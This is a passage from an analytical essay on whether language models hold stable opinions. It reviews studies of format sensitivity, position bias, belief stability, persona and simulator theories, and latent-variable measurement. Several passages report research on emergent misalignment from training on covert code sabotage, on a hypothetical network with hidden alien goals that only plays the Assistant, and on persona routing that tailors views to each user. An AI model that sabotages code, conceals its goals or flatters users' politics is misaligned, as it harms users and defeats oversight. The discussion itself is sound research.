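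*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. The researchers ranked each model's values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When the abstract comparisons allowed the neutral answers "equal preference" and "depends", the models gave one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

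Such high rates suggest that forced choice often creates a preference where there is none. But dropping the neutral answers made the remaining ones better at predicting what the models chose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Answers that came only from the form of the abstract questions should not have matched choices in such a different task. The forced-choice answers therefore seem to have been a mix of real priorities and arbitrary picks.

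When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues explain that some models chose a neutral answer so often that too few decisions remained for a meaningful ranking. This is plausible, but it means that many models show their priorities only when they have to choose. "Depends" can also be a considered answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so a model that gives it often may still have opinions.

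### Choosing "A" both times

Another argument against models having opinions is that they sometimes pick the same letter after the options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly records the indifference as a 50–50 split.

In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and some money, with the options shown in both orders. It took the car both times when the amount was \$1,000 and the money both times when it was \$10,000. At \$3,000, it answered "A" both times, regardless of which option that was. So the letter decided the answer only when the two options were close in value to the model. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made a model's ranking of outcomes better at predicting choices that weren't used to build the ranking.

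This result shows that a model can have clear preferences on some questions even if the position of the options affects its answer to another. It does not show that models use the letter to communicate indifference, because a simple bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. A small bias matters most when the options are nearly equal. Averaging would also improve the predictions in that case, since it removes the bias.

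Won and colleagues' results suggest that a repeated letter does not always mean indifference. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated its letter on far fewer of their dilemmas when it received the questions directly and could reason first. If every repeated letter did mean indifference, then the model stopped being indifferent on many of these dilemmas when the set-up changed.

The reply doesn't restore support for the ranking of lives by nationality either. If GPT-4o had always chosen the first option to express indifference between lives, Khan and colleagues would also have found equal scores on the four-point scale.

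### What theories of belief ask of consistency

The argument assumes that a real opinion stays the same however the question is formatted. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what it takes to believe something. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the main theories of belief while arguing that language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories and plans, can have beliefs.

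According to dispositional theories, to believe something is to be disposed to behave in suitable ways across many circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a person believes something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to get them what they want if it were true. Someone who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Because belief on these theories depends on a broad pattern of behaviour, a few exceptions need not rule it out. A model that favours rent control in essays, in advice and in most survey wordings would still show most of the pattern if it changed sides when the answer options were labelled with letters.

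On interpretationist theories, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer makes sense of its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that treating it this way must explain the behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or artefact, since otherwise a thermometer might count as a believer. The same test can be applied to format-sensitive answers. On the dilemma where Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, the rule "it picks B" predicts every answer, and attributing an opinion to the model doesn't improve the prediction. For Claude Fable 5, that rule would be right only about half the time, whereas assuming it favours one side is right 93% of the time.

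Representational theories, probably the most popular among philosophers of mind, hold that a belief is a state inside the believer. On this view, answers are only evidence of that state, and the form of the question could distort them. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that a system stores from judgements that are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would hold the stored beliefs and the activations would hold the active judgements. Reordering the options changes the activations but not the weights, so a model could in principle keep a stored opinion while its active judgements vary. But a survey could then hardly ever show that a model lacks an opinion, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

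Consistency isn't enough for belief on such theories either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that some representations are not beliefs. Believing something false is a mistake, but imagining it is not. A model could therefore represent the same claim in every conversation without believing it.

The argument that models have no opinions needs a stricter standard for holding an opinion than any of these theories clearly supports. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes one possible standard from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which requires, on the behavioural side, that a model "consistently outputs P" or something similar when asked directly. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) objects that many strict standards would rule out beliefs that real people hold. It proposes instead that a system with beliefs should respond to new information, categorise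 new beliefs as they develop and show "some kind of logical consistency".

Schwitzgebel's theory also allows for in-between cases. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, a being with only some of the dispositions that typically go with a belief is a borderline believer. If a model argues for a policy in essays but chooses survey answers by their letter labels, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it supports the policy. In the numbered argument, every inconsistency counts as the absence of an opinion, which leaves out this possibility.

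### Grading the stability of a belief

If belief can be a matter of degree, researchers could measure how stable each belief is. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose such a measure for factual beliefs in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model may give "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" the same high probability. If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris, because it hasn't ruled out a conflicting claim.

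They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

Here $x$ is any other tested statement that the model believes or is undecided about, $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is the probability of $P$ given $x$, and $t$ is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and 30 of them would each lower the probability of $P$ to $t$ or below, the stability of the belief in $P$ is 170/200, or 0.85.

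The researchers estimated the probabilities with a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then applied the same method to sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 open models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability without x explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

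They also tested whether the measure predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities, and challenged the model on each three times, as a user who disagreed might. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11, so the link with behaviour is weak.

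The threshold is also lenient, because it is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigns to any statement it classifies as a belief. With three categories, that can be as low as about one third, so a belief can count as surviving even if the probe gives it a less than 50% probability of being true.

The measure would need some changes before it could be used for opinions. It tests whether a belief survives other *claims*, and an opinion sometimes shouldn't. For example, support for a tax ought to weaken on the assumption that the tax raises no money. Dies and colleagues make a similar point about facts, noting that a false belief that resisted all evidence would be very stable. But reordering the options gives no reason to change sides, so a researcher could calculate the share of question formats in which a model favours the same side. For a model with a settled view, that share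 would ideally be 1.

### How much invariance is enough

People do not answer reworded questions with perfect consistency. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues asked six students to agree or disagree with 50 policy statements, along with a paraphrase, a negated version and a reworded opposite of each. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Negating a statement should reverse the answer, so the ideal kappa between answers to a statement and to its negation is close to −1.

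| | Paraphrase | Negated version |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

If any reversal ruled out an opinion, some of the students' political opinions would therefore not count as opinions. Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students across paraphrases but much less consistent under negation. The comparison probably overstates the students' consistency a little, because they answered all the versions in one questionnaire and could remember their earlier answers. Both models are also long out of date.

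Ceron and colleagues apply their own standard to each statement separately. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt and required a clear majority for one side. The majority had to stay on that side when they paraphrased the statement or reversed the order of the labels, and switch sides when they reversed the statement's meaning. If a statement fails, they conclude that the model is only reacting to the wording or to the position of the labels. This applies the no-opinion argument to single issues, where it is much easier to defend.

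On the statements that passed, the larger models favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also stricter law and order. They had no consistent position on migration. Ceron and colleagues therefore concluded that the models had a political bias, meaning a reliable preference on particular policies, but not a political worldview, which also requires consistency across policies.

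### Missing opinions on some issues

An unstable answer shows, at most, that a model has no opinion on that particular issue. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 changed sides on 23 of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, and Mistral 7B on 14. They never changed sides on the other 39 and 48, respectively. A model that guessed at random would pick the same side all ten times on only one proposition in 512, on average, so neither model was guessing throughout.

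GPT-3.5's contradictions on 23 of the 62 propositions fit at least two explanations. The model may have had no leaning on those 23 and a firm one on the rest. Or it may have had a leaning on all 62, with each wording having a 4.5% chance of producing an answer against that leaning. The two explanations predict different splits between "agree" and "disagree".

| Expected among the 23 contradictory propositions | Guessing on these 23 | 4.5% error on all 62 |
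|---|---|---|
| Answers split nine to one | fewer than 1 | about 18 |
| Answers split six to four or more evenly | about 15 | fewer than 1 |

Röttger and colleagues report that the instability was concentrated in a subset of the propositions, where the answers looked more like draws from a wide range of opinions. This pattern fits guessing better than rare errors. It suggests that the models had opinions on only some issues, although a fixed answering habit could also have produced some of the stable answers.

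Comparing multiple choice with free text is a harder test. Mistral's majority answer changed sides between the two formats on 23 propositions, and its free-text answers contradicted one another on ten. Even if these problems and the 14 earlier contradictions all fell on different propositions, Mistral would still have 15 on which it never contradicted itself across the 20 prompts. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation leaves at least seven. The true numbers are probably higher, because some propositions likely had more than one of these problems, but neither can exceed 39.

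Some of the surviving propositions may not reflect opinions. Two of the researchers read a sample of 200 free-text answers and found that 79% disagreed with the proposition, so a general tendency to disagree may explain some of the consistency. Testing negated versions of the propositions would help distinguish this tendency from opinions, because a model that holds an opinion against a proposition should agree with its negation.

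### Whether the argument also applies to people

Taken strictly, the argument would imply that many people have no opinions, because their answers often change even when the question stays the same. Converse accepted this conclusion for particular issues, but found that people were much more consistent about issues they had raised themselves.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects people too, but consider the instability of models "clearly much more extreme", though they did not test any people. The student responses in Ceron and colleagues' study support their claim for negation, but not for paraphrases when the comparison is with the largest model.

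A stronger reply is that people who waver on one question are stable elsewhere. Someone who gives two different answers about foreign aid may still vote for the same party for 40 years. In Freeder and colleagues' American panel, the people who knew where the candidates stood had very stable views on economic policy as a whole.

This reply defends the view that people have opinions by conceding that one unstable answer doesn't show a general lack of them. The same standard should apply to models, some of which also show stability elsewhere. Llama 3.1 405B's stated priorities predicted many of its choices in dilemmas, and the models in *MillStone* took the same side on 21 issues. Defending the strong version would require showing that answering habits produced these results as well. The weaker version requires much less evidence, and it fits a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash, which chose by letter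 on Won and colleagues' dilemmas mainly when it could not reason first.

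## The reading that models express personas which change with context

A model that supports rent control in response to one prompt and opposes it in response to the next may have no view on rent control, or it may have written as two different characters, each with a settled view. On the second reading, the context of a question affects which character answers, so unstable answers are weak evidence about how firmly any one character holds an opinion.

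### Simulators and the characters they write

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argues that the beliefs and goals expressed by a base language model, such as the original GPT-3, belong to the characters it produces rather than to the model itself. janus compares such a model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, and nobody concludes that physics has or hasn't learned the material. A base model can likewise produce both a socialist's blog post and a libertarian's without holding either set of views. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and complains that people draw conclusions about a whole model from behaviour that depends on the prompt.

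Some readers rejected the comparison. One commenter pointed out that predicting a text can take very different abilities from writing it. A person can write a list of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes, but a model predicting that list has to factorise each number if the number comes before its factors. So a network doesn't have to work by running a scene forward in time. The persona reading doesn't require this, because it depends only on the distinction between a model and the characters it writes.

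Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses a toy experiment to show why a model trained to predict text would learn to represent the text's authors. The experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. The network's articles contradicted one another, but most of them individually followed one coherent set of beliefs.

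To do this, the network has to infer the author's type from the opening statements. Suppose the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap. One statement from set A rules out a B-type author and makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type one, since O-type authors write such a statement only half the time. After five statements from set A, the probability of an A-type author is 32/33, or 97%. Andreas could read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible from five statements. Setting that internal state to the average for A-type articles made the network write A-type statements 89% of the time.

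Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots, which they compare to improvising performers. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot "thinks of" an object. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object at the start. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

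Opinions could work the same way. Ten messages about gardening don't establish what the character thinks of capital punishment, so two runs can give different opinions without contradicting anything the character has said. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by recording its object in a hidden monologue. A model that reasons before it answers could likewise settle on a view in its reasoning, but it wouldn't carry that view into a new conversation.

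### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to post-trained models. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. People who use a chatbot mostly interact with this character, so its traits should predict most of what the chatbot does.

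Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how models generalise from training. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, even though the training examples never mention harm. They explain that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. This would also explain why the same code doesn't make the model malicious when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

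They are unsure how complete this account is, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. A simple "router" falls in between, picking whichever persona training has rewarded in a given situation. Suppose training teaches a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore isn't lying. A router could in principle handle opinions the same way, selecting a progressive character for progressive users and a conservative one for conservatives, without either character being a flatterer.

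### The mixture formula

The persona reading gives the chance of an answer as an average over personas:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k w_k(\text{prompt})\, P_k(\text{answer})$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of persona $k$ given the prompt, the weights add up to one, and $P_k$ is the chance that persona $k$ gives the answer. In this strict version, the prompt affects only the weights. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version in which each persona's answers can also depend on the prompt.

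Suppose a model has two personas. The first agrees with a claim 10% of the time and the second 80% of the time. If a prompt gives them weights of 90% and 10%, the model agrees 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17% of the time. If another prompt gives them weights of 40% and 60%, it agrees 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 52% of the time. Greedy decoding, which picks the more likely answer, would switch from "disagree" to "agree", even though each persona's rate of agreement stayed the same.

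Kang and colleagues draw a related conclusion about asking models to play a character. A description such as "a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio" fits many people. If two runs give the nurse opposite views on gun control, the model may have portrayed two different nurses, and Kang and colleagues say that this is not a model error. They recommend using long life stories, which narrow the possibilities to nearly one person.

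They doubt that the formula still describes chat models well. They think post-training makes the personality part of the mixture largely independent of the prompt, so a chat model can no longer take on whatever character the context suggests. If that were entirely true, the persona reading would explain little about the models people survey.

### What the formula predicts

A change in the weights should affect many questions at once, in a fixed proportion. Suppose the two personas agree with a second claim 70% and 30% of the time.

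| | First persona | Second persona | Weights 90/10 | Weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 10% | 80% | 17% | 52% |
| Second claim | 70% | 30% | 66% | 46% |

Agreement with the first claim rises by 35 points and agreement with the second falls by 20. Each shift is the change in weight multiplied by the difference between the personas, so any other change in the weights would keep the same seven-to-four ratio. A habit of saying "agree" would raise both figures. Agreement with the first claim also stays between 10% and 80%, whatever the prompt.

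Zaller and Feldman's theory of how people answer survey questions has much the same mathematics, with one person's considerations in place of personas. But a persona has views on many subjects, so a context that shifts answers about taxes should also shift answers about policing if the personas differ on both.

Answers should also correlate more within one conversation than across separate conversations. With weights of 90/10, the model agrees with the first claim 17% of the time. Once it has agreed, the second persona's weight rises from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or 47%, as a statement from set A changed the likely author in Andreas's encyclopedia. The model then has a 43% chance of agreeing with another claim on which each persona has the same leaning as on the first. To test this, a researcher would have to use claims on different subjects, since a model might otherwise just repeat its last answer.

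The formula also implies that context which gives evidence about the writer should matter more than punctuation. Tiny changes of form can still matter if they give such evidence. The capital in "God" and the spelling of "organisation", which affected some models' World Values Survey answers, are both weak evidence about who is writing. If personas are the cause, the lower-case "god" should make answers less religious, and the British spelling should make them more like British people's answers. Shifts in arbitrary directions would count against the persona reading.

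Finally, context should have less effect once the prompt establishes who is speaking, because one persona then has nearly all the weight and little is left to shift among the others. Assigned personas were stable in the ADHD questionnaire study, which fits this prediction, though the prompts also described the symptoms that the questionnaire covered.

### Five writing tasks and 1.2 million choices

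The largest test of context is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), in which Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues put the same questions to five models in five deployment contexts and collected over 1.2 million choices. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. One line of the prompt gave the task, and another, after the two options, told the model to reason within it. The fifth, "neutral" context was the bare question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B, and every pair of options appeared in both orders.

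In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country had better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two asked which was more democratic and which had the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts produced different choices. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 tests (40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual questions).

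For Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested paraphrases and changes of temperature.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% | 7.5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that one comparison in 20 comes out significant when nothing has changed. Context clearly had an effect, but changing the temperature produced no more significant results than that assumption predicts, and the three out of 30 for paraphrase could easily be luck.

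The table does not show that context matters more than every change of form, because the test excluded the effect of option order. It used only the choices that stayed the same when the two options swapped places, about 80% of the total. The rest changed with the order, whether by chance or because of a position bias. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, option order was by far the most disruptive change of form for opinion questions.

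An earlier study found that ChatGPT consistently ranks the richer countries of the Global North above those of the Global South. Trhlik and colleagues found that on matters of taste, the gap between the two groups moved by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15, depending on the context. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned towards the South in the video script and towards the North when asked the bare question. Random disturbances would be unlikely to push all five the same way, though the models may share much of their training data. The finding also means that a bare survey question gives a view from one end of a model's range rather than its average view.

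In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving money, saving 100 elephants or gaining computing power for an AI. From 122,500 choices per model, the researchers estimated a utility for every outcome in every context, with "no change" fixed at zero. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, and rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes involving animals and human lives moved most, and world events such as nuclear war moved least.

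Exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. If preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 0.5, preventing the death is worth four such payments. If another context lowers the utility of the money to 0.2, the rate becomes ten, a 2.5-fold change, but the order of the two outcomes stays the same. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

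That figure compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair, so random error in the estimates also pushes it up. The typical difference between two randomly chosen contexts was about 1.55-fold. Some of the changes would still worry a developer. For six of the seven world regions, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death there when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. This happened for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

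The mixture formula can explain why the broad order survived. Nearly every character would rather save a life than go into debt, so changing the weights doesn't alter that preference, while characters disagree about elephants and dogs. But Huang's formula, in which form matters mainly when a model is close to undecided, predicts the same result without personas. The shared lean towards the South in video scripts is better evidence, since one might expect people who write such scripts to differ in this way from people who write essays. Because these were chat models, the lean also counts against the idea that post-training has made personality independent of the prompt.

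Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a context changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user wants to read. The audit of ChatGPT before the US midterms has the same ambiguity. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, according to preliminary results on CITP Blog. The answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised, which might reflect a slightly more partisan persona or the same Assistant choosing its points to suit the user.

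### The default persona inside the network

Looking inside the network could help separate these explanations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. They looked for the directions along which this activity varied most across roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to reviewers and analysts at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the reviewer and analyst end of this direction, and somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions.

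The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the difference between a model's average activity when it plays the Assistant and its average when it plays other roles. The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When the researchers pushed two base models along it, the models more often wrote first-person text in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports Marks and colleagues' claim that post-training mostly selects from characters that pretraining has already produced.

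Lu and colleagues say, however, that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant end when discussing coding but drifted away when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or philosophizing about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. So the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, much as the weights in the mixture formula depend on the prompt.

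The researchers could also prevent the drift. At several layers of the network, they replaced the internal activity $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position along it and $\tau$ is a minimum. If the position is above the minimum, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to the minimum. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

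These experiments were about harmful and bizarre behaviour, and the axis does not directly measure left or right leanings. A model could stay at the Assistant end and still change its view of tariffs. But someone could repeat Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks while holding the models near the Assistant end. If the differences between contexts come from other personas taking over, they should shrink. If they stayed the same size, the Assistant itself would be writing differently for different readers. Lu and colleagues' results allow for either outcome. Writing help in general kept the models within the Assistant's range, but requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it, and a request for a Reddit post could be either kind.

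### A preference for "A" belongs to no character

It is hard to imagine a persona that agrees with whatever comes first. Such a persona is even less plausible given Huang's data, where changing the labels could reverse the preference for first position.

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the equation was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. No ordinary character behaves like this, and they explain it as a failed attempt by the network to portray the Assistant. In their account, the network had learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable but also that it says "no" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks.

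This is a reasonable account of errors that disappear when a model has a better chance to get things right. DeepSeek V4 Flash's habit of choosing by letter, for example, mostly disappeared once it could reason. But the reply gives up part of the territory. If a position bias is a fault in the performance, then personas don't explain it, and the formula needs another term. Suppose the first option wins automatically in a share $b$ of cases and the personas decide the rest:

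$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-b)\sum_k w_k P_k(\text{agree}) + b \cdot F$$

where $F$ is 1 if "agree" comes first and 0 if it comes last. With $b = 0.3$, the persona mixture that agrees 52% of the time produces 66% in one order and 36% in the other. Counterbalancing gives 51%, and it turns the other mixture's 17% into 27%. So a study that averages over both orders would still detect the change of personas, but would measure it as a difference of about 25 points when the true one is 35.

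A supporter could instead say that the network sometimes simulates a document with no character in it. janus allows for simulacra that are not agents, and Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, given only a template placeholder as a message, continued as if it were completing a computer program. A bare multiple-choice question might similarly look like part of an answer key, where a plausible letter comes next. This might be true, but a theory that can attribute an answer to a character, a poor simulation of one, or a document without one can explain almost any result.

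### Enough personas can fit anything

Even without answer keys, the formula can be too flexible. For a single claim, a persona that always agrees and one that never does can produce any rate of agreement, given suitable weights. For 50 claims in five contexts, five personas can reproduce all 250 rates of agreement exactly, because each context can have its own persona, but a theory that fits the rates this way only redescribes the data.

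With two personas, there are 100 leanings and five pairs of weights to choose, so at most 105 free numbers have to account for the 250 rates. The theory can therefore fail, for example if the rate for the first claim rose by 35 points in one context and the rate for the second didn't change in the right proportion. A fair test needs many more contexts than personas. It should also estimate the weights from some of the questions and use them to predict answers to the rest.

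Smolin and Wilder take this kind of precaution in their work on beliefs. They warn that a single hidden number can encode any behaviour if the link between it and the answers is flexible enough. They therefore required the chance of choosing an action to rise steadily with the degree of belief, and checked whether a model fitted to some types of decision could predict another type. The fitted model's predictions were very accurate for the most capable language models. Independent evidence about the persona would help too. In Andreas's toy network, the internal state revealed the author's type before the network had written the rest of the article. If a similar reading predicted which side a chat model was about to take, the persona would be more than a label attached to the answer afterwards.

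### The context may have changed the question

Someone with settled tastes might name Switzerland as their favourite country over dinner and still write a video script about Brazil, because Brazil suits the audience. The models that changed their choices may likewise have understood the task. Trhlik and colleagues say that a deployment context, unlike an assigned persona, doesn't change who the model should act as. But they also say that the video script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it, and on questions about vibes and cool people, that is close to asking for the user's opinion instead of the model's.

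This objection doesn't apply to the factual questions, since a country's life expectancy is the same in an essay and on Reddit. The models still changed their choices on these questions in 31 of 100 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 14 of the 31, and it was more sensitive to context on the two factual questions than on the four questions of taste. The other four models' choices differed significantly in 21% of the factual comparisons and 38% of the taste comparisons, which suggests that a good part of the effect on taste comes from a sensible reading of the task.

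The factual shifts were also small. The gap between North and South moved by 0.4 places, and with so many repetitions even a slight change in how often a model picks Japan over Switzerland can be statistically significant. The persona reading can explain these shifts, since characters can differ in what they know as well as in what they like. Longer reasoning in a different style can also explain them, if it leads to different mistakes.

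### Who would hold the opinion

If models express personas, the question "does the model have an opinion?" is ambiguous, because "the model" could mean the network, one running conversation, or the Assistant.

Andreas argues that the network itself does not hold opinions, at least for a base model. If its training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect it to hold one belief about a disputed claim, and only the individual authors it represents in a given context have beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues agree that the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own. On this view, format sensitivity in a base model is no evidence of a defect, because a network that gave the same political answers in every context would be bad at predicting what people write.

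Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the holder of a model's opinions is a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. He calls its states "quasi-beliefs", which leaves aside whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Evidence from Smolin and Wilder fits this view. They had two models reason about an uncertain fact, such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled several separate lines of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers was between lines of reasoning. Different beliefs could therefore form in two conversations with the same network, although answers from one still helped predict answers in another. An opinion that lasts for only one conversation is not stable in the sense used here, however firm it is during that conversation.

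Marks and colleagues' candidate for the holder of opinions is the Assistant persona. It can have a stable opinion even if the network can also write as people who disagree, just as a novelist can hold views that the villain rejects. How far this opinion shows in the chatbot's behaviour depends on how much weight each persona has. Suppose the Assistant supports a policy 90% of the time and the other personas average 10%. The chatbot then supports the policy more often than not if the Assistant's weight is above 50%, and 74% of the time if it is 80%. Occasional persona drift, such as in a conversation about consciousness, would make little difference to the chatbot's overall rate of support.

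It then matters which tasks count as the Assistant speaking for itself. A script that the user will present as their own is weak evidence about the Assistant's views. An answer to "what do you think?" is better evidence, and so is advice, where the user relies on the Assistant's own judgement.

One of Marks and colleagues' experiments suggests that the Assistant is not cleanly separated from the other characters a model writes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances, so post-training had evidently made the Assistant's preferences affect text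 in the user's voice. Either the network itself has taken on those preferences, or the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. The same test would work for political opinions, with a coin that decides between two essays, but a political lean would probably have a much weaker effect than an aversion to mass poisoning.

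## The reading that models have real dispositions measured with error

A language model can also give opposite answers to one question without switching characters. Suppose it has a single position on rent control, but one form of the question pushes its answers towards "agree" and another pushes them towards "disagree". Researchers using different forms will then report different opinions. On this reading, the position is real and the disagreement comes from how the question is asked, much as Achen argued about people's unstable answers.

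### One position behind many answers

A latent-variable model makes this claim precise. Let $\theta_i$ be the model's position on issue $i$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that it agrees when the question has form $j$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_j\,\theta_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of agreeing, which is zero when the probability of agreeing is 50% and positive when it is higher. The bias $a_j$ is how much form $j$ shifts every answer, and the slope $b_j$ is how strongly answers in that form depend on the position. Drawing the answer at random adds noise. Huang's formula for two opposite forms is the special case in which the slopes are equal and the biases are equal and opposite.

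Suppose a rating form has no bias, a yes/no form has a bias of −3, and both have a slope of 2.

| Policy | Position | Agreement, rating form | Agreement, yes/no form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 2 | 98% | 73% |
| Rent control | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Tariffs | −1 | 12% | 1% |

The model supports rent control in one form and opposes it in the other, but it ranks the three policies in the same order in both. Anyone who knows each form's bias and slope can infer the model's positions from its ratings and use them to predict its yes/no answers.

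The main prediction of this reading is that a model's answers to some forms of a question should predict its answers to others. They have to predict differences between issues, because a model that always says "no" is perfectly predictable and has no opinions. If models had no positions, their ratings of policies would not help predict which policies get more yeses. If several personas with different priorities were answering, one number per policy would often not be enough to predict the answers.

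### Fitting a scale to paired choices

Mazeika and colleagues looked for such positions by having models choose between states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B".

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about a sample and fitted a scale to the answers:

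1. They paired outcomes at random, with every outcome in the same number of pairs, and asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt.
2. They recorded how often the model chose each outcome of a pair, averaged over the two orders.
3. They gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and adjusted these numbers until they reproduced the recorded choices as closely as possible.
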